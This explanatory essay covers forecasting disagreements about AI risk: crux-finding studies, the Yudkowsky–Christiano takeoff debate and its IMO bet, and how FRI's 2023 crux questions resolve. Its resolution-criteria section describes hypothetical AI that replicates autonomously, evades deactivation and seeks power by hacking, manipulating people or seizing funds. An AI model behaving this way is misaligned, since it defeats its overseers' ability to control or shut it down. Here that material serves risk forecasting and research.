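The 2023 groups' disagreement over how far to trust theory does not fit any of the five labels well. On the podcast, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models labelled this a value judgement, though it is about evidence rather than morals. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as a good reason for a belief. Moral disagreement may therefore be even rarer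 than the table suggests. But if people who argue about causes also disagree about what counts as evidence, research may not settle their arguments as easily as the researchers hope.

### Asking language models for cruxes

Asking a language model what the cruxes are would take even less effort. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this for their own forecasts, not for disputes between people. A model that forecasts the same event several times will give somewhat different reasons each time. The researchers define a crux as a factual question that the model answers differently across these attempts and whose answer might have changed the forecast.

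They used 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts of each, and 15 events from Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts of each. They mostly used small OpenAI models, and repeated the basketball test with three openly available models. For each game or event, a model first predicted what the cruxes would be. A model then compared the finished forecasts two at a time and listed the points on which they differed. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive. One point on which the forecasts actually differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

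To compare the two lists, the researchers took up to 25 questions from each and grouped those that would have to be settled together. They counted the groups that contained questions from both lists, then shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from and counted again:

| Source of the cruxes | Basketball, actual | Basketball, shuffled | Metaculus, actual | Metaculus, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
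| Predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Extracted from one finished forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes therefore matched the real ones less often than the shuffled lists did. The shuffled figure is roughly what one would expect if both lists had come from the same source, so the result means that the models predicted a noticeably different set of questions from the ones on which their forecasts later differed. It does not mean that they did worse than random guessing, because a list of random basketball questions would probably have fallen far below the shuffled figure too. Asking the models to be more specific did not raise the overlap.

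Some of the mismatch may come from the study's design. Each basketball forecast drew on one of three scouting reports for each team, so two forecasts could differ because they used different reports. For the Metaculus events, the model that predicted the cruxes saw only the question, while the forecasts used web searches. The researchers also counted every crux equally and did not test whether settling one would change the forecast, so some of their "real" cruxes may be trivial. Reber and colleagues did not test the lists on people. Their result gives reason to distrust a chatbot's account of what its own advice depends on, but it does not show how well a chatbot could identify why two people disagree.

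*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) judged cruxes by whether real forecasts changed. The team, which includes FRI researchers, gave eight models recent news about 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, a model had to propose a related one that would be answered within a given 30-day period. The researchers then compared the Polymarket question's average price in the day before that answer with its average in the day after.

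The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, equivalent to a market moving from 50% to about 57%. A randomly chosen moment scored 0.007, equivalent to a move to about 55%, and the moment with the largest change, chosen in hindsight, scored 0.129, equivalent to a move to about 71%. Only three of the eight models did reliably better than a random moment. The test left out the newest models because their training data might include the outcomes.

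Small differences in wording had large effects on a question's score. One market was about whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude proposed asking whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek proposed asking whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved sharply when the police arrested two men, so Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already adjusted, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

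This test has an advantage over FRI's surveys because Dai and colleagues observed changes in belief instead of asking people to predict them. But they can't be sure that the proposed question caused a price to move, since other news may have arrived on the same day. They also needed busy markets and answers within weeks. For AI risk, FRI has set up a slower test, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series in which anyone can forecast extinction from AI by 2100, four of the most informative events from the interviews, and extinction given each event. If one of these events happens, FRI can check whether forecasts of extinction change as people said they would.

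### What the opponents have to supply

Mandatory testing of AI systems was not a crux for the median participant on either side, though an observer in 2023 might well have picked it because the two groups differed so widely over it. Nobody could have learned this from the groups' public arguments about regulation; FRI had to ask for conditional forecasts, which it can also do in separate interviews and surveys.

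A joint exercise lets each side answer the other. LeCun's interview contains no reply to Yampolskiy's point about second chances, so the models can only record that the two positions conflict. In the 2023 exercise, each side could answer such points directly, and the organisers could compare forecasts from before and after. Separate interviews can't test how an opponent's argument affects someone's view, and a collection of podcasts can do so only if a guest returns and describes a change of mind.

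The opponents could also take part with less effort. The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a question and filling in your own probabilities to see what forecast results. Koçak and colleagues did not ask the speakers their root questions, because they wanted to help bystanders understand the debate rather than to reconcile the people in it. But someone could send LeCun and Yampolskiy the three questions and ask each of them how likely a catastrophe would be under each answer, which might take them an hour. If LeCun replied that none of the answers would change his forecast much, the differences the models found between the two men would be real, but they would not explain why he thinks the risk is small.

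## Named opponents looking for cruxes in public

Some opponents have put questions like these to each other and published the exchanges. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects advanced AI to kill everyone, has argued at length with several people who doubt parts of his case. Much of the argument is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff lasting years would give people time to see the danger and respond, but one lasting days might give no useful warning.

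### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog with thousands of readers. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry had. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander recalls that Hanson pictured many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention making others possible. Yudkowsky thought that one project might find a method general enough for it to pull ahead of everyone else.

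Thirteen years later, Yudkowsky claimed that events had supported his side. As he remembered it, Hanson had expected AI to advance one narrow field at a time, with rivals always close behind the leader. Yudkowsky thought three systems had refuted this: the Go program AlphaGo, the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold 2, and the language model GPT-3. He thought the years 2015 to 2020 had fit his view even better than he had expected, so he counted himself wrong for not having taken it further.

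The alignment researcher Paul Christiano looked at the same years and thought Yudkowsky's views had been "much more wrong than right". Both men gave their judgements in a published conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky cited no prediction that he and Hanson had fixed beforehand, so each observer could decide afterwards which events counted.

### The conversations of 2021

That conversation was one of a series that MIRI hosted on the chat service Discord in late 2021. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo went first, and Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Ngo and Soares wrote running summaries, and MIRI later published the complete logs, lightly edited. Christiano and Rohin Shah joined later, so the series involved four of the five alignment researchers named in FRI's most divergent question. The concerned group in 2023 would have learned a lot from these researchers changing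 their minds, but the researchers disagreed considerably among themselves.

According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how useful two ideas are: recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improved version does the same, and consequentialism, which here means choosing actions by their expected results. Yudkowsky thought both applied well to the real world, while Ngo thought they were wrong or at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed.

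Ngo had spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's views, so he afterwards wrote down his own in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He started from the observation that AI had met several grand challenges, including chess, with far less general ability than people had thought necessary. The two had found a real disagreement about whether a concept is good enough to reason with, but nobody can bet on that without first restating it as a question about an event.

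### Fast and slow takeoff

Christiano had already tried to do this. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

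Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly weaker one, which will already be transforming the economy. If a system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, so the earlier one would have taken off first. He also expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by then, leaving few easy gains for a newcomer. He thought AlphaGo had leapt ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the standard.

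Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner can contain 95% of the technology and have almost none of the effect. His examples were that chimpanzees share most of the machinery of the human brain but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the moon, and that no cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next and a tiny change in design can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the number falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations, while if each produces 1.001, it grows by about the same factor.

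Each man then explained why he discounted the other's evidence. Christiano said that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every AI as useful as possible, so AI's usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky said this showed only that AI might differ from evolution, not that its progress would be smooth. He thought the human case proved that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. As for the trillions, he said that inventors often succeed away from where most of the money goes. The Wright brothers' spending on their aeroplane, for example, was a tiny part of what the world was spending on better ways to travel.

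In a later round between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked what the history of innovation could contribute to the discussion. He said that whether a much better algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, however modest most past innovations have been. The 2023 groups had a similar dispute over base rates, but Yudkowsky and Christiano both argued from history and disagreed about which parts of it resembled AI.

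### Looking for something to bet on

Yudkowsky thought that the first world-ending AI might be the first to find what he called the "core of generality", whatever it was that let brains evolved for chipping flint go on to build spaceships. Christiano called such models of AI "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on them. They tried to find a bet late into the night of 14 September 2021, and again in the comments once MIRI had published the log:

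| Proposed test | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant | Would quickly reach something under $10 million a year, then double every year | Would not be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a huge leap within two | Only a sudden jump in value would surprise Christiano more than Yudkowsky |
| Nvidia's share price | Would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI | No prediction | Christiano would be betting against the market, not against Yudkowsky |
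| World output grows by 10% in a year before any catastrophe | Very likely | Hard to achieve, but possible | Yudkowsky could not win until the world ended |
| Income from machine translation | About $100 million a year, more likely to double each year than to grow tenfold | Use might jump, but income might not | Yudkowsky gave no probabilities |
| Graphs of AI performance against model size | Had not jumped much in the past | The decisive system might not cause a jump on existing tasks | Neither predicted a shape that the other ruled out |

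Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to agreeing on a bet when they discussed Codex. Yudkowsky said he might take a bet in which Christiano described how its income would develop and he took "literally anything else". Christiano objected that he would then lose if the product simply failed, which he thought as likely as Yudkowsky did. He wanted to bet only on whether income would jump. Yudkowsky then worried that competition might hold income down even if the product suddenly became far more useful. They would have needed to measure jumps in usefulness itself, but had no agreed way to do that.

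Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on how to measure progress in AI. Christiano suggested tracking how much less computing power a given task needs each year. Yudkowsky said that would be a cool thing to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. He complained that Christiano thought "in a different language" and said he couldn't tell which events would fulfil Christiano's predictions.

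Christiano and Yudkowsky each named something that would count for the other side. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's story. Neither expected his own example to happen soon.

In the comments, Yudkowsky suggested why the search was so hard. He expected business as usual until the world abruptly began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth all the way to the end, so both forecast the next few years by extending current trends. Christiano accepted that they might agree about the near future, though he doubted it. But if they did, he said, Yudkowsky could not later point to those five years as proof that he had been right. This follows from Bayes' rule, since an event that two people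 thought equally likely gives an onlooker no reason to trust one more than the other.

Christiano said that his main update from the conversation was about Yudkowsky's position, not about AI. He had assumed that anyone who expected a world-ending AI to come out of nowhere should also expect AI products worth $100 billion a year to come out of nowhere. Yudkowsky did not expect such products, largely because he thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep them off the market. Once Christiano understood this, he saw that many of the tests he had in mind would not distinguish their views, which left them with less to bet on.

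### The Olympiad bet

In another exchange that November, they found an event to which they assigned different probabilities. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six hard problems over two days, and researchers had made winning a gold medal a grand challenge for AI. Christiano published the terms of a bet in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would reach the gold standard, within the contestants' time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had given it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but that was not part of the bet.

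Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so if it happened he would earn one "bit of epistemic credit", since log₂(16/8) = 1. If it didn't, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, since log₂(92/84) = 0.13. Taken literally, this meant that someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. A reader objected that this was far too strong when neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote.

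He also wrote down how the result would change his mind, much as Kahneman's protocol requires. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%. To be consistent, he would have to lower his hard takeoff probability to about 28% after four years without a gold medal. By FRI's measure, the question's value to him on hard takeoff was a little over 1% of the maximum, about as much as the median skeptic expected to learn from the best question in the 2023 exercise.

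Christiano reported that he and Yudkowsky had found no other clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky replied that he had first named several outcomes that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion on training one model. But Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and he expected spending on that scale only after humanity had faced the danger from AI. In a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but admitted that Yudkowsky would have trouble winning that bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

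Even the Olympiad bet was loosely worded. Yudkowsky had predicted that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Christiano explained how he would judge the result, in a comment on Manifold's prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours and would get no partial credit. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. After he posted these rules, but before the result was known, traders put the chance of success at 45%.

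In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI had scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that both systems solved the first five problems and neither solved the sixth. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had worked alone, and three former medallists graded its proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that extra time, parallel attempts or the freedom to submit only the best answer could raise a team from bronze to gold, and he declined to comment on results whose makers had not disclosed their methods in advance. Christiano's rules had already addressed several of these issues.

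Yudkowsky won the bet. A later comment under Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming the result.

### What the result was evidence for

Christiano had warned in 2022 that the bet would mostly test his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, so a sudden success there would reveal little about progress in crowded, expensive fields, the subject of his argument with Yudkowsky. There was also hardly any trend to extrapolate. He even thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. One reader of the post reported losing track of which underlying models of the world the two men disagreed about.

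The result was ambiguous even as evidence about mathematics. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) blamed this on an unlucky set of problems. The systems solved five that were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* gave more weight to the companies' use of general-purpose language models without outside tools. Christiano had mainly worried about a specialised theorem prover getting lucky in an easy year. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve the hardest problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

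In 2021 he first thought that gold by 2025 was out of reach. That same week, before any new AI result appeared, he looked at past problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate to 8%. He later suspected that people overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that wanting to be consistent had kept his final number too low. He also said that progress in AI mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He therefore learned something about his own forecasting from the bet that he probably would not have learned from an argument without numbers. But his admission that he lost on the Olympiad does not show that he now gives a hard takeoff a 50% chance.

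### Arguing in front of readers

Nobody recorded what the participants in these conversations believed about the main question at the start and end, so we can't calculate how far their views moved. Rosenberg and colleagues could do this for their participants in 2023. The participants here were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's own institute hosted the talks, and the people who joined were willing to argue for hours and have every line made public. Others with the same opinions might have found cruxes more easily, or refused to look for them.

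Both men were also thinking of the audience. Christiano wanted bets on the record mainly so that it would be more obvious in hindsight whether events had vindicated Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky talked about what would impress a "Wise Reader", and wrote that he had failed to stop people from nodding along to arguments like Hanson's. FRI gave its participants aliases, but a person known for an opinion risks their reputation by abandoning it. Arguing in public may therefore lead people to hide some changes of mind, but it can also pressure them to concede a clear defeat.

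The exchange lacked some of the rules that adversarial collaborations use. Yudkowsky invented a character called Simplicio to speak for the other side, and concluded that Simplicio could give no concrete picture of a slow takeoff. He admitted that he could not state one of Christiano's arguments as Christiano would. At one point Christiano could not tell whether Yudkowsky had misunderstood him, was not trying to understand, or was just being annoying. An arbiter could have made each man describe the other's view to the other's satisfaction before they started looking for bets.

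### Writing the disagreement down together

Holden Karnofsky, whose essays the skeptics read for FRI's exercise, tried something closer to this with Soares. They argued in writing, then Karnofsky drafted a summary that both revised until they were reasonably happy with it. He published it in 2023. Soares thought that training an AI to do research good enough to matter would almost certainly give it dangerous goals, such as gaining resources, unless somebody found countermeasures. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely, at least with some kinds of training. He reported that the discussion had changed his views somewhat, though he still disagreed with Soares. They had located their disagreement precisely, but the most direct way to test it would be to train such an AI, which Soares considers dangerous.

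In 2025 two camps of forecasters wrote a joint essay about what they had in common. One had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. The other had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and predicts that its effects will spread over decades. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much more capable systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. Both camps also thought that AI would probably master most existing benchmarks before long, that alignment remained unsolved, and that governments needed to be able to follow what AI companies were doing. They still disagreed about how soon the more capable systems would arrive. Success on existing benchmarks would not require either camp to change its mind, because both expected it.

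## What has happened since to the events forecasters named

The Olympiad result that won Yudkowsky his bet with Christiano also settled a question from FRI's 2022 tournament. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win its first gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but an AI did so in July 2025. FRI has now scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Nearly all the cruxes from the 2023 exercise run to 2030, so FRI can't score those yet.

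### How the tournament's forecasts of AI fared

Besides the Olympiad, participants had forecast how well AI would do on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Language models scored much higher on all three than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what happened:

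| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so by less. They gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, Bayes' rule would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. But the same improvements in language models probably produced all four. If the results count as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts' view by only two to four to one.

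An earlier experiment had a similar outcome. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Anyone can join Metaculus, so being generalists can't fully explain the superforecasters' errors.

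The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 320,000. The true figure was about 10,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The climate and AI specialists may have been different people, but this pattern is a reason to doubt that insight into AI fully explains the experts' better AI forecasts.

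Over all the scored questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and they easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. FRI partly attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The skeptics of 2023, who relied heavily on base rates, could take some encouragement from how well the simple rules did. The concerned could answer that predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

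Accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with forecasts of long-run risk, but this is weak evidence about AI in particular, because someone could score well by being right about topics other than AI, such as hydrogen. A more direct test would compare people's accuracy on the AI questions alone with their worry about AI. Even that would be incomplete evidence, since someone can predict a high score on MATH without having any opinion about whether AI will kill people.

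More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### What would count as a yes

Many of the 2023 questions could resolve "yes" early, but a "no" generally can't be confirmed until the deadline, which is 1 January 2030 for some and 31 December 2030 for others. The table gives each group's median forecast for eight of the events, followed by its median probability of existential catastrophe if the event happened. At the start of the exercise, the median probability of existential catastrophe was 0.1% among the skeptics and 25% among the concerned.

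| Event | Chance, skeptics | Chance, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, skeptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| AI reliably writes long, faultless programs | 70% | 65% | 0.12% | 25% |
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| The US requires testing before deployment | 10% | 80% | 0.10% | 21% |
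| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI | 5% | 30% | 0.20% | 30% |
| Investment in AI collapses | 5% | 12% | 0.05% | 10% |
| Superforecasters become much more worried | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| AI forecasts better than superforecasters | 19% | 33% | 0.20% | 26% |

For the first six events, this section gives only the standard each has to meet, not whether it has happened. A panel will decide several of the questions, so any earlier judgement on those is provisional.

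**Dangerous capabilities.** For this event to count, METR or a project with similar objectives must conclude that the leading models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". Rosenberg and colleagues add that the replication plans must be detailed enough to carry out without direct human help, and that evaluators must see all three abilities in the real world or in a close simulation.

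Incidents in which AI agents get into another organisation's computers therefore don't settle the question alone. They may bear on the second ability, since access and computing power are resources. But an agent can break into a system without being able to copy itself, and if its developer promptly stops it, it hasn't shown that it can survive a shutdown. An evaluator also has to conclude that the AI has the abilities in question. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, might qualify as a project similar to METR, but a panel of researchers from Open Philanthropy or a similar group would decide. Each evaluator applies its own standard of effectiveness. If evaluators disagree, a panel of experts will try to determine what most of them believe.

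The coding question, whose wording comes from Metaculus, requires an AI to be able to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" before 1 January 2030. A software company could have AI write most of its code without meeting this standard, because its programmers might still find and fix the mistakes. One bug-free program would not be enough either, since the AI has to succeed reliably. A "yes" would surprise few people in either group.

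**New mathematics.** An AI must be "responsible for the solution" to the Collatz conjecture or to a still unsolved Hilbert problem (from his 1900 list) or Millennium Prize problem. A proof of a special case does not count. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges whether the AI was responsible, meaning that the key pieces of the solution came from prompting it. The panel might have to separate the AI's contribution from that of the mathematicians using it, and rely on others to check the proof.

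FRI later asked a new panel of experts a similar question in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), but this time the question was whether AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem. The standard was looser and the list of problems shorter, so the answers can't show whether opinion has changed since 2023. The median concerned participant said a solution would lower their forecast of catastrophe to 20%, so a major success for AI in mathematics would not necessarily strengthen the case for alarm.

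For the testing event to count, the US government must have implemented "regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". Voluntary agreements with AI companies would not qualify and, on the natural reading, neither would state laws. The question doesn't specify which systems the rule must cover, who must do the testing, or whether a rule that a later government repealed would count.

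The two groups' forecasts on testing differed so much that the answer will be strong evidence about which group forecast US regulation better. A "yes" would favour the concerned group's median by eight to one, and a "no" would favour the skeptics' by 4.5 to one. But neither group's median forecast of catastrophe depended on the answer, so being right about testing will do little to strengthen either group's case in the main dispute.

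**Shutdown.** Developers must attempt "to disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" that cost at least $10 million, after it has shown power-seeking behaviour. They may act by choice or on a regulator's orders. FRI listed seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough:

- taking a large amount of computing power;
- opening or taking over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
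- trying to manipulate people into acting for it;
- getting into the control system of infrastructure or a factory;
- acquiring, seizing or interfering with weapons;
- spreading itself, or getting round its developers' or users' attempts to limit it;
- hacking.

The system must do these things autonomously, but the question doesn't require proof that it sought power for its own sake. A model that hacked another computer to finish an assigned task could qualify. It may be harder to judge whether its developers then tried to disable it. People could reasonably disagree if the developers stopped one training run, added restrictions or kept the model from the public while continuing to study it, and the question provides no panel to decide.

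**Investment.** For a "yes", annual corporate investment in AI worldwide must "fall to 25% or below its 2021 level" in a named dataset from the research firm NetBase Quid. The question can't resolve "no" before the deadline, however much companies invest in one year, because a crash could still come. Both groups predicted that such a crash would make them less worried. If they were right, the gap between their medians would shrink from about 25 percentage points to about 10, with nearly all of the movement coming from the concerned group.

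**Superforecasters.** For this event to occur, FRI must survey the tournament's superforecasters again in 2030, and their median probability of existential risk from AI by 2100 must be at least 5%, about thirteen times the 0.38% they gave in 2022. The full list of questions refers to "X-risk", which could include catastrophes that leave some people alive, while another table refers to extinction. The result could also depend on which superforecasters are still willing to answer eight years later.

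### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

FRI's own research bears directly on the last question in the table, which is whether an AI in 2030 will be "more accurate than the median forecast from a team of 10 superforecasters" on 100 questions. Half of the 100 would be on subjects with long records to draw on, such as the price of oil, and half on subjects without them, such as a close mayoral election in a small town.

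The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest whose questions are similarly divided. Some come from data on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices, and others from prediction sites. AI systems matched superforecasters on the first kind in May 2026. A few months later, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a Cassi AI system had also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction sites, where judgement about one-off events matters more.

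FRI could not statistically distinguish the best AI systems from superforecasters on the two kinds of question combined. This does not show that they are equally good, since a test can fail to detect a real difference. Superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so FRI estimates statistically how they would have done on the questions that AI systems have answered since. FRI acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable with time, and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

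Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, rejects the claim of parity between AI systems and superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, the company argues that one new round would only "reset the clock on the fundamental flaw". It has not found AI systems as good as superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

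Metaculus provides evidence from outside the company. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's best human forecasters beat AI systems by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments and were still ahead of individual systems in May 2026. However, Metaculus's questions are short-term, and FRI's latest results came out after May. The fairest verdict for now is that the 2023 question is in dispute, with AI much closer to a "yes" than the skeptics' 19% would suggest. Someone still needs to put the same new questions to both sides.

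Even a clear "yes" would do little to reconcile the two groups. Taking the medians at face value, the skeptics' forecast of catastrophe would double to 0.2% and the concerned group's would rise slightly to 26%. The ratio between their odds would fall from 333 to about 175, but the gap in percentage points would widen a little. The groups also couldn't settle the matter by asking the winning AI for the probability of extinction, because its track record too would be based on questions that were answered early.

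### Did people change their minds as they had predicted?

FRI could check this by asking the same 22 people for new forecasts after an event on the list has happened. It would need to compare each person's forecasts, because the group median could move as expected even if some individuals had made large errors. No such follow-up appears to have been published.

The skeptics had said they would worry more if superforecasters' forecasts of extinction reached 5%. The closest available evidence is FRI's early-2024 survey for its conditional trees, in which two of seven superforecasters had raised their forecasts, the higher of them to 4.2%. AI has since won Olympiad gold and far exceeded the tournament's benchmark forecasts, and the survey is too old to show how those superforecasters have responded.

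FRI now tracks opinion through LEAP, a much larger project introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It regularly surveys 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert expected large changes by 2030, with AI assisting with 18% of working hours in the United States and using 7% of the country's electricity, but neither figure is a forecast of danger.

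In its eighth wave, in 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time, about AI's effect on human society by 2040. Panelists had first answered it in the summer of 2025. Asking the same people again can show whether they have changed their minds, which surveying different people can't. But to learn whether they changed their minds as they had expected to, FRI would also need conditional forecasts they made before the events in question.

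The same wave included a question on when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In 2022 the tournament's experts had expected advanced AI in 2046 and its superforecasters in 2060. The superforecasters' date is now 13 years earlier and falls before the experts', but the surveys are not directly comparable because both the participants and the definition changed. The 2026 definition required AI to outperform at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panelists also gave their dates on the assumption that such AI would arrive before 2100, which makes the dates earlier than they would otherwise be.

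Even if the superforecasters now expect powerful AI sooner, their estimates of extinction risk need not have risen much. The skeptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI by 2100 and still saw very little risk. An earlier arrival would mainly add years in which something could go wrong.

LEAP panelists also forecast the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. That outcome resembles the tournament's definition of a catastrophe but is much milder than extinction. A rise in the superforecasters' answers would not show that they had reached the 5% threshold in the 2023 question, since they might have become more worried about disasters that most people would survive.

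Small differences in how FRI words and reports a question can also mislead readers about what people believe. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI revised its account of one result after critics pointed out a mistake. The question had involved predicting other people's judgements, not giving one's own probability that something will happen. Anyone looking for a change of mind between two surveys first has to rule out a change in how the question was worded or reported.

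A smaller study could provide a better test of whether people follow through on their conditional forecasts. METR (2025) and FRI asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to forecast how much AI progress would speed up, and how that would affect society, given each of several possible results from tests of how well AI can do AI research. If METR obtains one of those results, it can ask the same people again. There would be less room to argue about whether the event had happened, because an evaluator would have measured it.

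Superforecasters and specialists agree more closely about some nearer dangers. Their estimates have so far been fairly similar in FRI's studies of how AI might help people carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks. These specialists are a different group from the concerned participants of 2023, so the similarity doesn't show that the two groups from that year now agree. Both kinds of attack have precedents, and researchers can test how much help an AI gives without waiting until 2100. A superforecaster can accept that evidence and still think human extinction very unlikely.

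## What small updates show about the method

Over eight weeks of argument, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics. Whether these changes are too small depends on how far a good discussion should move reasonable people. A theorem from 1976 implies that, under certain assumptions, it should bring them to full agreement.

### Agreeing to disagree

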